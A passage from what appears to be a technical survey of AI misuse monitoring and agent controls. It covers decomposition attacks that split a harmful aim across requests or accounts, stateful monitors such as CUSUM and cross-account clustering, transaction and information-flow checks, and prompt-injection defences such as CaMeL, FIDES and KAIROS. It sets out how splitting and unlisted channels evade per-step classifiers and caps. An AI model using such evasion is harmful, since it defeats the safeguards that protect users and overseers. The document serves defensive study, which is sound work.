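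This would let investigators connect the records of one task, but somebody still has to keep the running total. Suppose the record allows $100 and the agent places an $80 order with each of three retailers. Each retailer checks the signature and finds that $80 is within the limit, but the total is $240. To prevent this, each retailer would have to check the remaining balance with a shared service and reserve the money before accepting the order. The agent's provider or the payment service could run this service.

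The same problem arises when an agent delegates work. Luitel proposes that any authority passed to another agent should keep the task reference and stay within the original limit. If three helpers each receive a copy of a $100 limit, they can spend $300 in total without any of them exceeding it. To prevent this, the helpers need to draw on one balance, or the first agent has to divide the $100 among them.

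At present, each company in a purchase can verify only the part it sees. A retailer may recognise the agent's provider but not the particular agent, and the payment service may identify the customer by a different label. A card issuer can add up spending on its own cards if it knows they belong to the same customer, but it can't see spending on other issuers' cards. The customer has a fuller view if all the cards draw on one bank account, because the fall in its balance shows the net total, whichever agents spent the money. However, the balance shows a card payment only after it has settled, when it is too late to refuse it.

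Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) records the limits a user approved and the information each participant received. These records can help settle a dispute, but Luitel notes that the protocol doesn't determine who bears the loss. The AI AGENT Act, a Senate bill from July 2026, would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records of their actions. It would not expressly require a verifiable chain of evidence across companies. The US standards agency NIST is also working on identity and permissions for agents, but its initial effort covers only agents that operate inside an organisation.

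## Classifiers that judge single actions and monitors that keep a history

Limits work well when the overseer can count what matters, such as records or dollars. Most misuse of language models can't be counted this way. For example, there is no way to measure how much fraud a request for help with a letter involves. Providers therefore use classifiers, often language models themselves, to score how likely a request is to be part of something harmful. A *stateless classifier* judges each request without any record of earlier ones, so it has the same weakness as a per-step cap. A *stateful monitor* also uses information from earlier steps when it judges later ones.

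### Harm that no single request contains

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, give a formal definition of a *decomposition attack*. A user with a harmful aim h sends requests q₁ to q_k such that

q_i ⊭ h for every i, but q₁ ∪ … ∪ q_k ⊨ h,

where ⊨ means "is enough to achieve". No single request achieves the aim, but all of them together do. This is the most extreme kind of superadditivity, because each part has a harm of zero and the whole has a harm of one. Adding up the harm of each part can't reveal it, since a sum of zeros is zero.

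Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, make the definition checkable by a program. They list the pieces of functionality that a harmful task requires and record which pieces each party has received. The task succeeds when one party has all of them. This record is a state that doesn't depend on the order or number of requests. A provider that could see it would only need to refuse the last missing piece, but a provider sees requests and accounts and can't see who ends up with the answers.

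*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) reports that splitting has worked against stateless classifiers, both in the paper's own tests and in a cyberattack campaign that Anthropic described in 2025.

A better stateless classifier can't solve the problem when honest users send the same requests as attackers. Suppose 1,000 people send the same request in a month, and one of them will use the answer to do harm. A classifier that reads only the request has to treat all 1,000 alike, and even the best one can only estimate the chance of harm at 1 in 1,000. The provider must either answer everyone or refuse everyone, including the 999 honest users.

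Real harmful and harmless requests are seldom identical, so a classifier usually has some signal for telling them apart. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) measured this signal by AUC, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Llama-Guard-3-8B, an open safety classifier, had an AUC of 0.60 on prompts from decomposition attacks and 0.71 on jailbreaks, prompts written to get a model to drop its refusals. Training it on a fifth of the test material raised these figures to 0.76 and 0.89.

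Sun, Zhao and colleagues made the test harder by collecting 11,393 honest requests for the same 365 pieces of functionality that their attack tasks needed. Five of the eight scoring methods could distinguish requests for these pieces from ordinary traffic, with AUCs of 0.969 to 0.989. But none could tell the attackers' requests from honest requests for the same pieces, because the text didn't show how the answer would be used. After the researchers removed a stock phrase that their software had added to the honest requests, all eight AUCs were between 0.49 and 0.54.

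### Adding up evidence

A monitor with a history can ask how well everything it has seen fits misuse compared with honest use. Let p₁ be the probability of a sequence of steps under misuse and p₀ its probability under honest use. The likelihood ratio p₁/p₀ measures the evidence for misuse. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a whole sequence is the probability of the first step, times that of the second step given the first, and so on. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

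log [p₁(x₁, …, x_T) / p₀(x₁, …, x_T)] = Σ log [p₁(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}) / p₀(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1})].

Each step contributes its own log-likelihood ratio, given the steps before it. The sum is split-invariant because if a step x consists of two parts y and z, then p(x) = p(y) · p(z | y) under both hypotheses, so the log-likelihood ratios of the parts add up to that of the whole step. The one exception is when the split itself is informative. If people who misuse a system split their requests more often than honest users do, splitting is evidence of misuse and should change the total.

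Suppose every step is 1.5 times as likely under misuse as under honest use, given the earlier steps, and the overseer multiplies these ratios and raises an alarm when the product exceeds 20. The product is 1.5⁷, or 17.1, after seven steps and 25.6 after eight, so the overseer raises an alarm at step eight. A stateless classifier with the same threshold never raises an alarm, because the ratio for each step is only 1.5. If all the evidence arrived in one step, both would raise an alarm.

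The condition "given the earlier steps" is essential. If a faulty app sends the same request eight times, the seven repeats may add no evidence, in which case the correct ratio is still 1.5. A monitor that multiplied eight separate ratios of 1.5 would get 25.6 and wrongly flag an honest user. Multiplying overlapping estimates of a solution's success double-counts evidence in the same way.

A threshold of 20 also limits false alarms to at most 5% of honest sessions, however long they run. Under honest use, the expected ratio for the next step is 1, because averaging p₁/p₀ with weights p₀ adds up p₁ over all possible steps. The running ratio therefore behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and plays only fair games. A gambler who stops on reaching $20 can get there at most one time in 20, or the games would be profitable. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections*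 (2026) explains the general result, *Ville's inequality*, by which the probability that the ratio ever exceeds 1/α is at most α.

Even so, 5% is a lot if misuse is rare. If 100 of a service's million users are misusing it, up to about 50,000 honest users could trigger the alarm. The prior odds of misuse are then about 1 to 10,000, so a ratio of 25.6 raises the chance of misuse to only about 0.26%. For misuse to be more likely than not, the ratio has to exceed 10,000, which takes 23 steps that each multiply it by 1.5. An early alarm is therefore a better reason to investigate a user than to ban them.

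The true probabilities are unknown, so a developer has to estimate the likelihood ratio. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) did this to predict when an agent would fail at its task. A separate program scored each of the agent's steps, and a simple statistical model, trained on a few hundred labelled runs, converted the scores so far into an estimate of the ratio.

Because an estimated ratio can be wrong, the method doesn't rely on the threshold of 1/α. It records the highest ratio in each run of a calibration set of successful runs, then sets the threshold so that few such runs would exceed it. To limit the false-alarm rate to 5% with 95% confidence, it needs at least 59 successful runs. In the best case on one dataset, stopping doomed runs early preserved 90% of the agent's accuracy while using 80% of the tokens. The guarantee covers new runs that resemble those in the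 calibration set. That assumption is reasonable for an agent's ordinary mistakes but weaker for deliberate misuse.

### Combining scores over a long session

Many monitors combine step scores in simpler ways. The table compares five rules, using each step's log-likelihood ratio as its score. The first column covers eight suspicious steps with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 each. The second column adds 100 ordinary steps, with a ratio of 0.9 each, before those eight. The threshold of 20 on the likelihood ratio is 3.00 on the log scale.

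| Rule | Eight suspicious steps | The same after 100 ordinary steps | Weakness in long honest sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.41 | 0.41 | one high score by chance raises an alarm |
| Mean | 0.41 | −0.07 | ordinary steps dilute later evidence |
| Sum of the three highest | 1.22 | 1.22 | three high scores by chance raise an alarm |
| Plain running sum | 3.24 | −7.29 | ordinary steps build up credit |
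| Running sum that resets at zero | 3.24 | 3.24 | a run of high scores by chance raises an alarm |

When a monitor judges a session by its highest score, false alarms become more common as the session gets longer. If an honest step has a 1% chance of exceeding the threshold, independently of the others, the chance of a false alarm is 10% in ten steps and 63% in 100. Requiring three such steps to raise an alarm reduces the chance to 8% in 100 steps, but it is above 99% in 1,000. A monitor that adds up the highest scores therefore needs a threshold that rises with the length of the history.

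The mean, by contrast, rarely causes false alarms in long sessions, but it can't exceed the highest single score. *Peak + Accumulation* (2026) shows that the same holds for any weighted average. If every step scores 0.5, the session scores 0.5 whether it has one step or a hundred.

The plain running sum is the log-likelihood ratio of the whole session, so it keeps the 5% limit on false alarms. But it assumes that a session is either entirely misuse or entirely honest. If an account changes hands after 100 ordinary steps, those steps have already lowered the sum, so the alarm goes off only at the new user's 34th suspicious step.

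The last rule, known as CUSUM (for "cumulative sum"), dates from 1954. It adds each score Z_t to the running total but never lets the total fall below zero:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + Z_t).

*Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) equivalently describes S_t as the largest sum of scores over all possible starting points. Using the monitor therefore doesn't require knowing when misuse began.

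The reset means giving up the lifetime limit on false alarms. Suppose a gambler stakes a new dollar on the fair games before every step. On average, the gambler holds as many dollars as they have put in. CUSUM crosses a threshold of 20 when one of those dollars has grown to $20, so by then the gambler has put in at least $20 on average. This guarantees an average of at least 20 honest steps before a false alarm. That is very few, although the true average is usually higher. Guaranteeing an average of 10,000 steps requires a threshold of 10,000, and the monitor then needs 23 suspicious steps to raise an alarm instead of eight.

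*Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI* (2026) restates a classical theorem that, among rules with the same average time to a false alarm, CUSUM has the shortest worst-case expected delay as that time grows long. The theorem applies only if the scores are true log-likelihood ratios.

In practice, developers often use a classifier's score minus a baseline. *SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) converts the risk score for each turn of a conversation into log-odds and subtracts κ, the average for honest conversations. This isn't quite split-invariant, because it subtracts κ once per turn, however much the turn contains. With a true log-likelihood ratio, a step that carries no information adds exactly zero.

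On three collections of conversations, Yan and colleagues' monitor, SafeDream, raised its alarm an average of 1.06 to 1.20 turns before the model gave a harmful answer. Five classifiers that judged each turn separately raised theirs, on average, after the harmful answer. SafeDream's false-positive rate was between 6.6% and 8.0%. Its early warnings came mainly from the component that predicts how the conversation might continue, while CUSUM mostly reduced false alarms.

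Adding up scores helps only if the individual scores contain some evidence. *Amplify, Don't Create* (Corll, 2026) found that CUSUM could amplify slightly raised scores, but did nothing when the underlying classifier scored harmful and harmless actions alike. The tests used only a handful of independent tasks, but the conclusion also follows from the arithmetic, because adding up scores that contain no evidence produces a total that contains none.

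The best rule for scoring a whole run also depends on how the evidence is spread across its steps. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) compares such rules on 13 datasets. The maximum was best or tied for best on only three. The mean of the three highest scores helped in arithmetic, where a wrong answer slightly affected several steps. The maximum did well on agent tasks, where a single step usually revealed the failure.

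Thresholds set on test data may not carry over to real conversations. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) reports false alarms on about 1,000 harmless conversations with up to 16 user turns. The developers had set each monitor's threshold to catch 90% of the misuse in a separate test set. One monitor flagged 11.6% or 20.0% of the harmless conversations, depending on which version of the test set they had used to set its threshold. Two other designs flagged none.

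### Keeping a history for each user

A provider can't store and reread everything a user has written, so it has to choose what to keep. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues compared a rolling window, which keeps the latest requests, with their buffer, which keeps the 30 requests with the highest individual scores out of as many as 400. A language model then reads the stored requests together and judges the user.

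The rolling window worked well when about half of a user's requests were harmful, but poorly when few were, because it discards old requests however suspicious they are. The buffer raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 when Llama-3-70B read the requests, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the much smaller Llama-Guard. Keeping the right requests is therefore not enough, since the model also has to identify how they fit together. Even with the buffer, accuracy declined as the share of harmful requests fell. The 30 most suspicious of 400 honest requests look more suspicious than a typical 30, and the sum of the three highest scores has the same weakness.

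This design assumes that the provider can trace each request to the user who sent it. In the 2025 campaign, Anthropic identified the misuse only afterwards, by combining evidence from separate sessions.

### A monitor that works across accounts

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues built a monitor that makes such connections while requests are arriving. It handles each request in four stages:

1. *Local score.* An ordinary monitor reads the request and its conversation and scores how suspicious they are, from 0 to 1.
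2. *Embedding.* Another model turns the text into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. *Clustering.* The program compares the embedding with the centres of existing clusters of past requests from all users. The request joins the nearest cluster or, if none is close enough, starts a new one. Comparing it with the cluster centres is much faster than comparing it with every earlier conversation.
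4. *Escalation.* A language model reads the request alongside the most suspicious entries in related clusters and decides whether to refuse it. This happens only if the request's own score is fairly high or if the highest scores in the cluster add up to more than a threshold.

The last stage triggers when the sum of the highest scores is high enough and enough entries are individually suspicious. Early versions caused many false alarms because ambiguous requests stayed in a cluster's memory for too long. Removing duplicates and passing on only the most suspicious entries reduced the false alarms.

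They tested the monitor on 50 cybersecurity tasks that an attacker had spread over many accounts, hidden among honest conversations from public datasets. GPT-4.1 mini judged requests for both the new monitor and an ordinary one without a shared history. In the table, recall is the share of campaigns in which the monitor refused at least one harmful request.

| Honest conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Recall | Honest conversations with a refusal |
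|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | with shared history | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | with shared history | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | ordinary | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | with shared history | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100 | ordinary | 85.0% | 9.01% |

With 100 honest conversations for each harmful one, the new monitor also reduced the time to detection from 37.2 harmful steps to 25.4. It caught 85.0% of campaigns, compared with 68.3% for the ordinary monitor. The detection time for a missed campaign is counted as the campaign's full length, so part of the reduction comes from catching more campaigns rather than catching the same ones sooner. The extra delay was negligible for about 99% of requests because the slow final stage rarely ran.

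Brown, Bhargav and colleagues report that the monitor's advantage persists but narrows as honest traffic becomes very large. The table doesn't show this clearly, because it gives the gap in recall at different rates of false refusals. The gap is 6 to 12 percentage points with ten times as much honest traffic and about 11 points with a hundred times as much. Still, there is good reason to expect some narrowing, because more honest traffic puts more innocent but suspicious-looking requests into every cluster.

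False refusals are also a bigger problem at scale. One simulation had 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 honest ones. At a false refusal rate of 1.47%, the monitor would disrupt about 400 honest conversations, and at 4.30% about 1,170. On a large commercial service, the honest share would probably be far higher than in these tests. Refusing requests on this evidence would therefore disrupt many honest users, and a provider might prefer to have a person review the cluster.

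### Raising the alarm at the right time

A monitor can recognise a harmful run without identifying when the harm occurs. Pramod and colleagues tested this on about 6,200 records of conversations between a user, an agent and its tools. Some contained decomposition attacks, and others contained *prompt injections*, where an instruction hidden in a tool's output takes over the agent. Each harmful record has a *harm window*, which opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the overall aim. A monitor's timing counts as correct only if its first alarm falls inside this window.

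The table gives results on decomposition attacks for four of the 17 monitor configurations tested, with Gemma 4 26B-A4B as the monitor. Thresholds allowed false alarms on at most 10% of honest records.

| What the monitor judges | AUC | Harmful runs flagged | First alarm in the harm window |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message alone | 0.904 | 78.4% | 33.4% |
| The purpose of all requests so far | 0.960 | 95.6% | 16.6% |
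| The agent's current action, given the history | 0.952 | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| Quotations that another model picks from the history | 0.953 | 93.2% | 49.5% |

The monitor with the highest AUC had the worst timing of the four. AUC compares the scores of whole runs, so it doesn't measure when a high score occurs. Almost all the badly timed alarms came too early, often while the agent was taking preparatory steps that were harmless in themselves. The monitor that judged the purpose of the requests often reacted to the user's message just before the window opened. After the researchers corrected for this, its timing was about as good as that of the monitor that judged the agent's actions.

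An early alarm isn't necessarily a failure, because stopping the run early prevents the harm if the monitor is right. The 10% limit on false alarms means these monitors usually didn't flag honest runs. Allowing alarms up to four messages before the window raised the timing scores of five monitors by 14 to 27 percentage points. A monitor that accumulates a score is likely to raise early alarms, because the score crosses its threshold when there is enough evidence, whether or not the harm is near.

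Pramod and colleagues found stronger evidence of a problem in records where the agent refused the harmful request. Most of the models they tried still flagged 28% to 48% of these records when judging actions, even though the agent had done nothing wrong. The flags partly reflected what the user wanted. They may help in deciding whether to investigate a user, but they are a poor guide to when to interrupt an agent.

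Judging actions also worked for more kinds of misuse than judging the purpose of requests. On prompt injections, the monitor that judged the agent's actions in context had an AUC of 0.985, while the one that judged purpose had an AUC of 0.521, little better than guessing. One limitation is that a single model wrote all the agents' messages and simulated their tools. Another is that the researchers chose the thresholds using the test data. With thresholds from separate data, Gemma's timing scores on decomposition attacks were about 12 points lower on average.

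### Looking for a shared purpose without accounts

*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the provider sees a single stream of anonymous requests and has to find related ones from their text alone. Ordinary embeddings are of limited use here because two parts of the same task may have little in common on the surface.

The system therefore computes two embeddings for each request. A standard model represents the request's literal meaning. A second model, which the researchers trained on roughly 6,900 harmful aims and their parts, places requests that serve the same aim close together. Training moved the embeddings of harmful requests with the same aim closer to each other, and used honest requests only as examples to move harmful ones away from. This kept honest requests from forming clusters of their own.

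TwinGate first checks whether a new request has nearly the same literal meaning as an earlier one. If so, it repeats the earlier verdict, which prevents a popular harmless question from looking like a coordinated campaign. Otherwise, it blocks the request if the second embedding is close enough to that of any earlier request.

One match is enough, so this is a maximum over the whole history. The researchers also tried requiring two or three matches, while keeping false positives below 0.2%.

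| Matches required | Harmful aims with at least one blocked request | Average position of the first blocked request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 2.65 |
| 2 | 73% | 3.40 |
| 3 | 51% | 4.11 |

With one match, a user gets an average of 1.65 answers before the first refusal. Blocking one request doesn't always stop the whole task, so 77% is an upper estimate of the share of tasks the system prevents.

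TwinGate is fast because it uses small models. On four graphics processors, it handled more than 1,700 requests a second, and 99% of them took less than 300 milliseconds. A processor with 40 gigabytes of memory held six million past requests, which is about an hour of traffic at full speed, so a busy provider has to add memory or merge similar entries. In tests of merging, the system worked almost as well with a quarter of the storage.

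Sun, Zhao and colleagues, two of whom had helped develop TwinGate, later retested it along with a monitor modelled on Brown, Bhargav and colleagues' design. They set thresholds so that each monitor refused at most 1% of honest requests for the same functionality and at most 0.5% of ordinary requests. Under these limits, both monitors blocked almost nothing, and the best of the eight monitors they tested let 97.6% of harmful tasks through.

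The two sets of results differ largely because the tests used different kinds of honest requests. TwinGate's original test included many honest requests, but the researchers hadn't chosen them to match the harmful ones. In the retest, the honest and harmful requests were for the same things. The retest also used adapted versions of both monitors on artificial programming tasks, so it doesn't show how Brown, Bhargav and colleagues' own system would perform. Still, it shows that a low false-positive rate on general traffic is weak evidence of how often a monitor will wrongly flag the honest users whose work most resembles misuse.

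### Where linkage comes from

Sun, Zhao and colleagues prove that no monitor can tell from requests alone whether separate users are pooling their answers, because the same requests could arrive either way.

They also estimated how much this missing information would help. A monitor with exact information about what functionality each request provided, but none about who would receive the answers, had to refuse about 22% of the matched honest requests to stop every task. A monitor that also had information about who pooled answers could stop every task without refusing any of those honest requests. A better language model can help recognise what requests provide, but the provider needs some other way to link requests whose answers are pooled.

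Without linkage, a history can also make a monitor less fair. Suppose eight strangers each send one request that is 1.5 times as likely under misuse as under legitimate use. If the monitor treats them as one user, the combined likelihood ratio is 25.6 and all eight come under suspicion. The monitor has combined the ratios correctly, but no single user made all eight requests.

*Verified identity* is the most direct way to link a person's actions. If each person can have only one account, the account's history is also that person's history. Verified identity also helps a provider recognise honest users. In Sun, Zhao and colleagues' analysis, stopping every task meant refusing 17.5% of matched honest requests when every honest user looked new, but only 0.8% when honest users returned under recognisable accounts. This advantage largely disappeared against attackers who adapted to refusals. Providers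 also can't tell from verified identity alone that two real people are working together, or that one person is using two providers that don't share information.

Identity checks exclude people without the right documents and may discourage lawful questions about illness, debt or abuse. Privacy-preserving credentials could reduce this problem by letting someone prove they are a distinct, verified person without revealing who they are. The provider could then link requests under the same credential without knowing the person's name. Charging for each new account is cheaper, but a charge high enough to deter an attacker may also exclude honest users with little money.

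*Scoped authorisation* avoids part of the problem by restricting a provider's most dangerous functions to accounts with permission for a stated purpose, such as testing the security of a company's own network. The provider can then check whether an account has permission instead of guessing what other accounts are doing. This makes access harder for people who can't easily get permission, such as students and independent researchers. It also works only for functions that the provider can separate from ordinary use, because requiring permission for a function that thousands of honest users need every day would burden all of them.

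*Provenance* is a record of where a request came from or where its answer went. An overseer could add up the evidence for a job if a signed task reference, like the one proposed for purchases, stayed with the job as one agent delegated it to another. Labels that travel with the data can do something similar within a company's own systems. But the record ends when someone copies an answer into a system that doesn't track provenance.

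All these sources work better when the provider keeps more information for longer. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) proposes a way to search past sessions for a shared aim, but warns that this would involve storing and searching sensitive histories. This raises questions about consent, how long to keep the data, who may see it and who checks the searches. Storing embeddings instead of full conversations takes less space but doesn't remove the privacy problem, because embeddings are still derived from what users wrote. The paper presents its method as a way to select cases for review, not as a complete defence, and its experiments don't establish how common such attacks are in practice.

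A provider can limit these drawbacks by collecting strong evidence of linkage only for its most dangerous functions. Most users would then keep their privacy, while those who need the restricted functions would accept closer monitoring. This requires the provider to know in advance which functions are dangerous, and a harmful task made up entirely of ordinary requests would still get through.

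## Checks on the state that is reached

An overseer who can say which outcomes are unacceptable can check the outcome directly, without having to infer what a user is trying to do, as a misuse monitor must. The overseer lists forbidden or required states, works out which state an action would produce, and checks that state against the list. If the state is acceptable, the action goes ahead; otherwise the overseer blocks it, or reverses it if it has already happened.

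### At least 950 records

Suppose at least 95% of the 1,000 customer records must remain. Many databases can enforce this with a *transaction*, a group of changes that take effect together or not at all. A program opens a transaction, carries out the agent's deletion inside it and counts the remaining records. If there are at least 950, the program commits the transaction, which makes the changes permanent. Otherwise, it rolls the transaction back and the table stays as it was.

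The agent can delete 50 records in one call or in 50 calls, and a 51st deletion fails either way because it would leave 949 records, which is a forbidden state. Splitting can also make an allowed change fail, because each intermediate state has to pass too. For example, an agent that replaces 100 outdated records with corrected copies passes if it does everything in one transaction, but fails if it tries to commit the deletions first.

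The rule's 95% has to refer to the original 1,000 records. If it referred to the number left after each deletion, the agent could again delete most of the table in stages. If the program only counts rows, the agent can add 1,000 blank ones and then delete all the originals. The overseer therefore needs a fixed list of the original records and has to count how many are still there and intact.

### Turning history into state

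Some rules concern what an agent has done. For example, a company might forbid an agent to send anything outside after reading a secret. Reading leaves the records unchanged, so the database looks the same whether the agent sent a message before or after reading the secret. The rule is broken only if the agent sent the message afterward.

Adding memory to the state turns any rule about history into a rule about state. Let s be the state of the database and h the list of the agent's steps so far. A rule that forbids certain lists then forbids every enlarged state (s, h) in which h is one of those lists. The full list grows with every step, but a monitor can often store much less. One bit is enough to stop an agent from sending messages after it reads a secret. The bit is 0 until the agent reads a secret and 1 from then on, and the monitor blocks every outgoing message while the bit is 1. Splitting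 a message into ten shorter ones doesn't help the agent, because the monitor blocks all ten.

The histories a monitor must tell apart determine exactly how much memory a rule needs. The monitor must tell two histories apart if some further sequence of steps would be allowed after one and forbidden after the other, and otherwise it can treat them as the same.

| Rule | What the monitor has to remember | Memory |
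|---|---|---|
| Send nothing outside after reading a secret | whether the agent has read one | 1 bit |
| Delete at most 50 records in the whole run | the number deleted, from 0 to 50 | 6 bits |
| Never edit any of the 1,000 records twice | which records the agent has edited | 1,000 bits |
| Never pay the same invoice twice | every invoice paid so far | grows without limit |

The third rule needs this much memory because the monitor has to distinguish every possible set of edited records. If the agent edited different sets in two histories, some record belongs to only one of the sets, and editing that record now would break the rule after one history but not after the other. There are 2^1,000 possible sets, so distinguishing them takes 1,000 bits under any encoding.

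A monitor's memory protects against splitting only if two half-steps leave it in the same state as the whole step would. A count of deleted records meets this condition, but a count of calls doesn't, because splitting a step adds a call.

### What a monitor can enforce by stopping a run

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) describes such monitors as *security automata*. A security automaton has a set of memory states, one or more starting states, and a rule that gives the next memory state for each permitted step. It runs alongside the program it supervises and checks each step before the program takes it. If the rule permits the step from the current memory state, the step goes ahead and the memory state is updated. Otherwise, the monitor stops the program.

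Schneider proved that a monitor of this kind can enforce a policy only if the policy meets three conditions:

1. *Each run can be judged by itself.* The monitor sees what the program did, but not what it would have done in other circumstances.
2. *Later steps can't repair a violation.* The run might end at any moment, so the monitor can't let a violation pass in the hope that the program will put it right.
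3. *Every violation occurs after a finite number of steps.* Otherwise there is never a moment at which the monitor should step in.

Policies that meet all three conditions are called *safety properties*. One example is the rule that 950 records must remain at every moment. The rule that 950 must remain at the end of the run fails the second condition, because an agent could delete 100 and restore them later. A monitor that can only stop the run has to enforce the stricter rule, which also forbids some harmless work. The rule that every customer who pays eventually gets the service fails the third condition, because the customer could still get the service after a delay of any length.

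A deadline turns that promise into a safety property, but the property may still be unenforceable if the deadline is measured in hours rather than program steps, because a monitor can halt a program but can't stop time from passing. Schneider also assumes that the program can't alter the monitor's memory and that the monitor recognises every way of performing a restricted action. An agent can get around a rule against sending messages if it has a way to send them that the rule's definition leaves out.

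Information flow fails the first condition. Suppose an agent reads a confidential report and then sends the message "All fine". The message reveals something about the report if the agent sends it only when profits are up, and nothing if the agent would have sent it whatever the report contained, but the run looks the same in both cases. A monitor can prevent such leaks only by enforcing a stricter policy, such as the one-bit rule, which also blocks messages unrelated to the secret.

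### Holding actions until the check

A monitor can enforce more policies if it can delay an action and release it later. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) presents such a monitor for coding agents. The agent works inside a virtual machine, and every file change or network request must pass through the monitor, whether it comes from a tool call or a script the agent wrote. The monitor can release an action, refuse it or defer the decision.

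If the monitor defers a file change, it applies the change to a copy that only the agent can see. If it defers an outgoing request, it holds the request and gives the agent a stand-in reply. The agent keeps working, and the monitor decides before anything becomes irreversible. In one example, a web guide tells the agent to install a small program that runs whenever someone saves a version of the code. Many legitimate projects use such programs, so the instruction alone doesn't show whether this one is harmful. The agent installs it on the copy, and the program then tries to send out a private key. The monitor refuses the request and discards the installation.

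Sometimes the agent needs the real answer to a request before it can continue, so the monitor has to decide on that request at once. Other actions can't be undone. *Agent libOS* (2026) points out that messages to people and calls to outside services can't take part in a database transaction. *Cordon* (2026) therefore holds irreversible actions until all the checks have passed. A transaction inside the PocketOS database would not have protected against a call that removed the whole database and its backups.

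A delayed check can also be out of date. If two agents each start from 1,000 records and delete a different 50 on their own copies, both copies pass with 950 records, but merging them leaves 900. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and Yao, 2026) discusses two remedies. The program can reject a change if anything about the record has changed since the agent read it, but this also blocks safe work, such as when someone has only added an audit note. Or it can evaluate the rule itself when the change is written, which blocks only changes that would break the rule.

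### Labels that stay with the data

The one-bit rule is crude, because reading one secret stops an agent from sending anything. *Information-flow control* is more selective. It labels each piece of data, combines the labels when data are combined, and checks the resulting label where data leave the system.

A confidentiality label can be the set of people allowed to read something. If Ana, Ben and Cara may read a budget, and Ben, Cara and Dan may read a staffing plan, then only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both:

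{Ana, Ben, Cara} ∩ {Ben, Cara, Dan} = {Ben, Cara}.

Before the agent sends the summary, a program checks that every recipient is in this set. An integrity label similarly marks data as trusted or untrusted, and anything that draws on untrusted data is also untrusted.

Intersections don't depend on order or grouping, and intersecting with the same set twice changes nothing. The label on a result therefore depends only on which sources went into it. An agent can copy the budget line by line, summarise it, translate the summary and merge it with other text, and the label at the exit will be the same however many steps it takes.

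This is hard to apply to language models. A model processes everything in its context together, so nobody can tell which parts influenced a given sentence. It is safest to assume that all of them did, so a single web page can make everything the agent does afterwards untrusted. Applying the rule this strictly would stop prompt injections, but it would also stop most useful work.

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2025, avoids the problem by using two models. According to *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), a privileged model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model, which has no tools, extracts information from e-mails, web pages and other untrusted sources. An interpreter runs the program, stores the extracted information in labelled variables, and checks the labels before every tool call. An instruction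 planted in an untrusted source can't add a step to the program, though it can change what a variable contains.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's FIDES, which lets the agent plan as it goes. FIDES hides data in a variable only if showing the data to the planning model would make the label on the model's context more restrictive. The planner can open a variable, but the context then takes on that variable's label. The planner can also query a separate model for a restricted answer, such as whether an e-mail contains a meeting request. A yes-or-no answer carries only one bit, so the overseer may decide to let the planner act on it.

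Splitting becomes a problem again if the planner can ask many such questions, because a limit of one bit per question is only a per-step cap. Twenty yes-or-no answers can identify any six-digit number, since 2^20 is more than a million. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) tests a version of FIDES that lets the planner look at yes-or-no values, and limits the total number of calls for this reason.

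FIDES also allows one kind of leak, because it tracks data that the agent copies into a message but not what an observer could infer from the agent's choice of actions. Costa and colleagues accept this because blocking such inferences would rule out nearly all public actions once the agent had read anything secret.

### What the labels stop and what they cost

Most tests of these designs use AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated tasks in banking, travel, office work and messaging. The attacks are prompt injections. Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks on an ordinary agent running GPT-4o and none on FIDES with its checks switched on.

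The ordinary agent completed an average of 84% of tasks across the four areas when there were no attacks. Checking labels without hiding any data also stopped every attack, but lowered that average to 42%. FIDES reached 50%, and its lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points with o1, a stronger reasoning model. Some of the remaining failures were intended, because many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and do what it says, which the policy forbids when the file is untrusted.

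Results for CaMeL vary widely with the model and set-up. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) reproduces figures from CaMeL's developers, who found that it completed from 1.4% of travel tasks with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 81.4% of office tasks with o4-mini. Later reruns found lower averages. In *SecureClaw*'s test (2026), CaMeL completed 29 of 97 tasks, and none of 629 attacks succeeded. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), it completed 37.5% of tasks with its policies switched on, while a newer design that always enforces its policies completed about twice as many.

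Hempel and colleagues compared CaMeL with KAIROS, using GPT-4.1 as the agent. Like CaMeL, KAIROS labels data. It releases an action if the action's important details, such as the recipient, come from a trusted source. A second language model decides the uncertain cases.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without attacks | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% | 59.8% |
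| CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% | 40.7% |
| KAIROS | 2.7% | 85.1% | 69.5% |

Refusing every uncertain action, instead of delaying the decision, cut KAIROS's completion rate on attack-free tasks to 42.7% without making it measurably safer. KAIROS used 17.7% more tokens than an unprotected agent on ordinary tasks, whereas the CaMeL paper reports using nearly three times as many as an unprotected agent.

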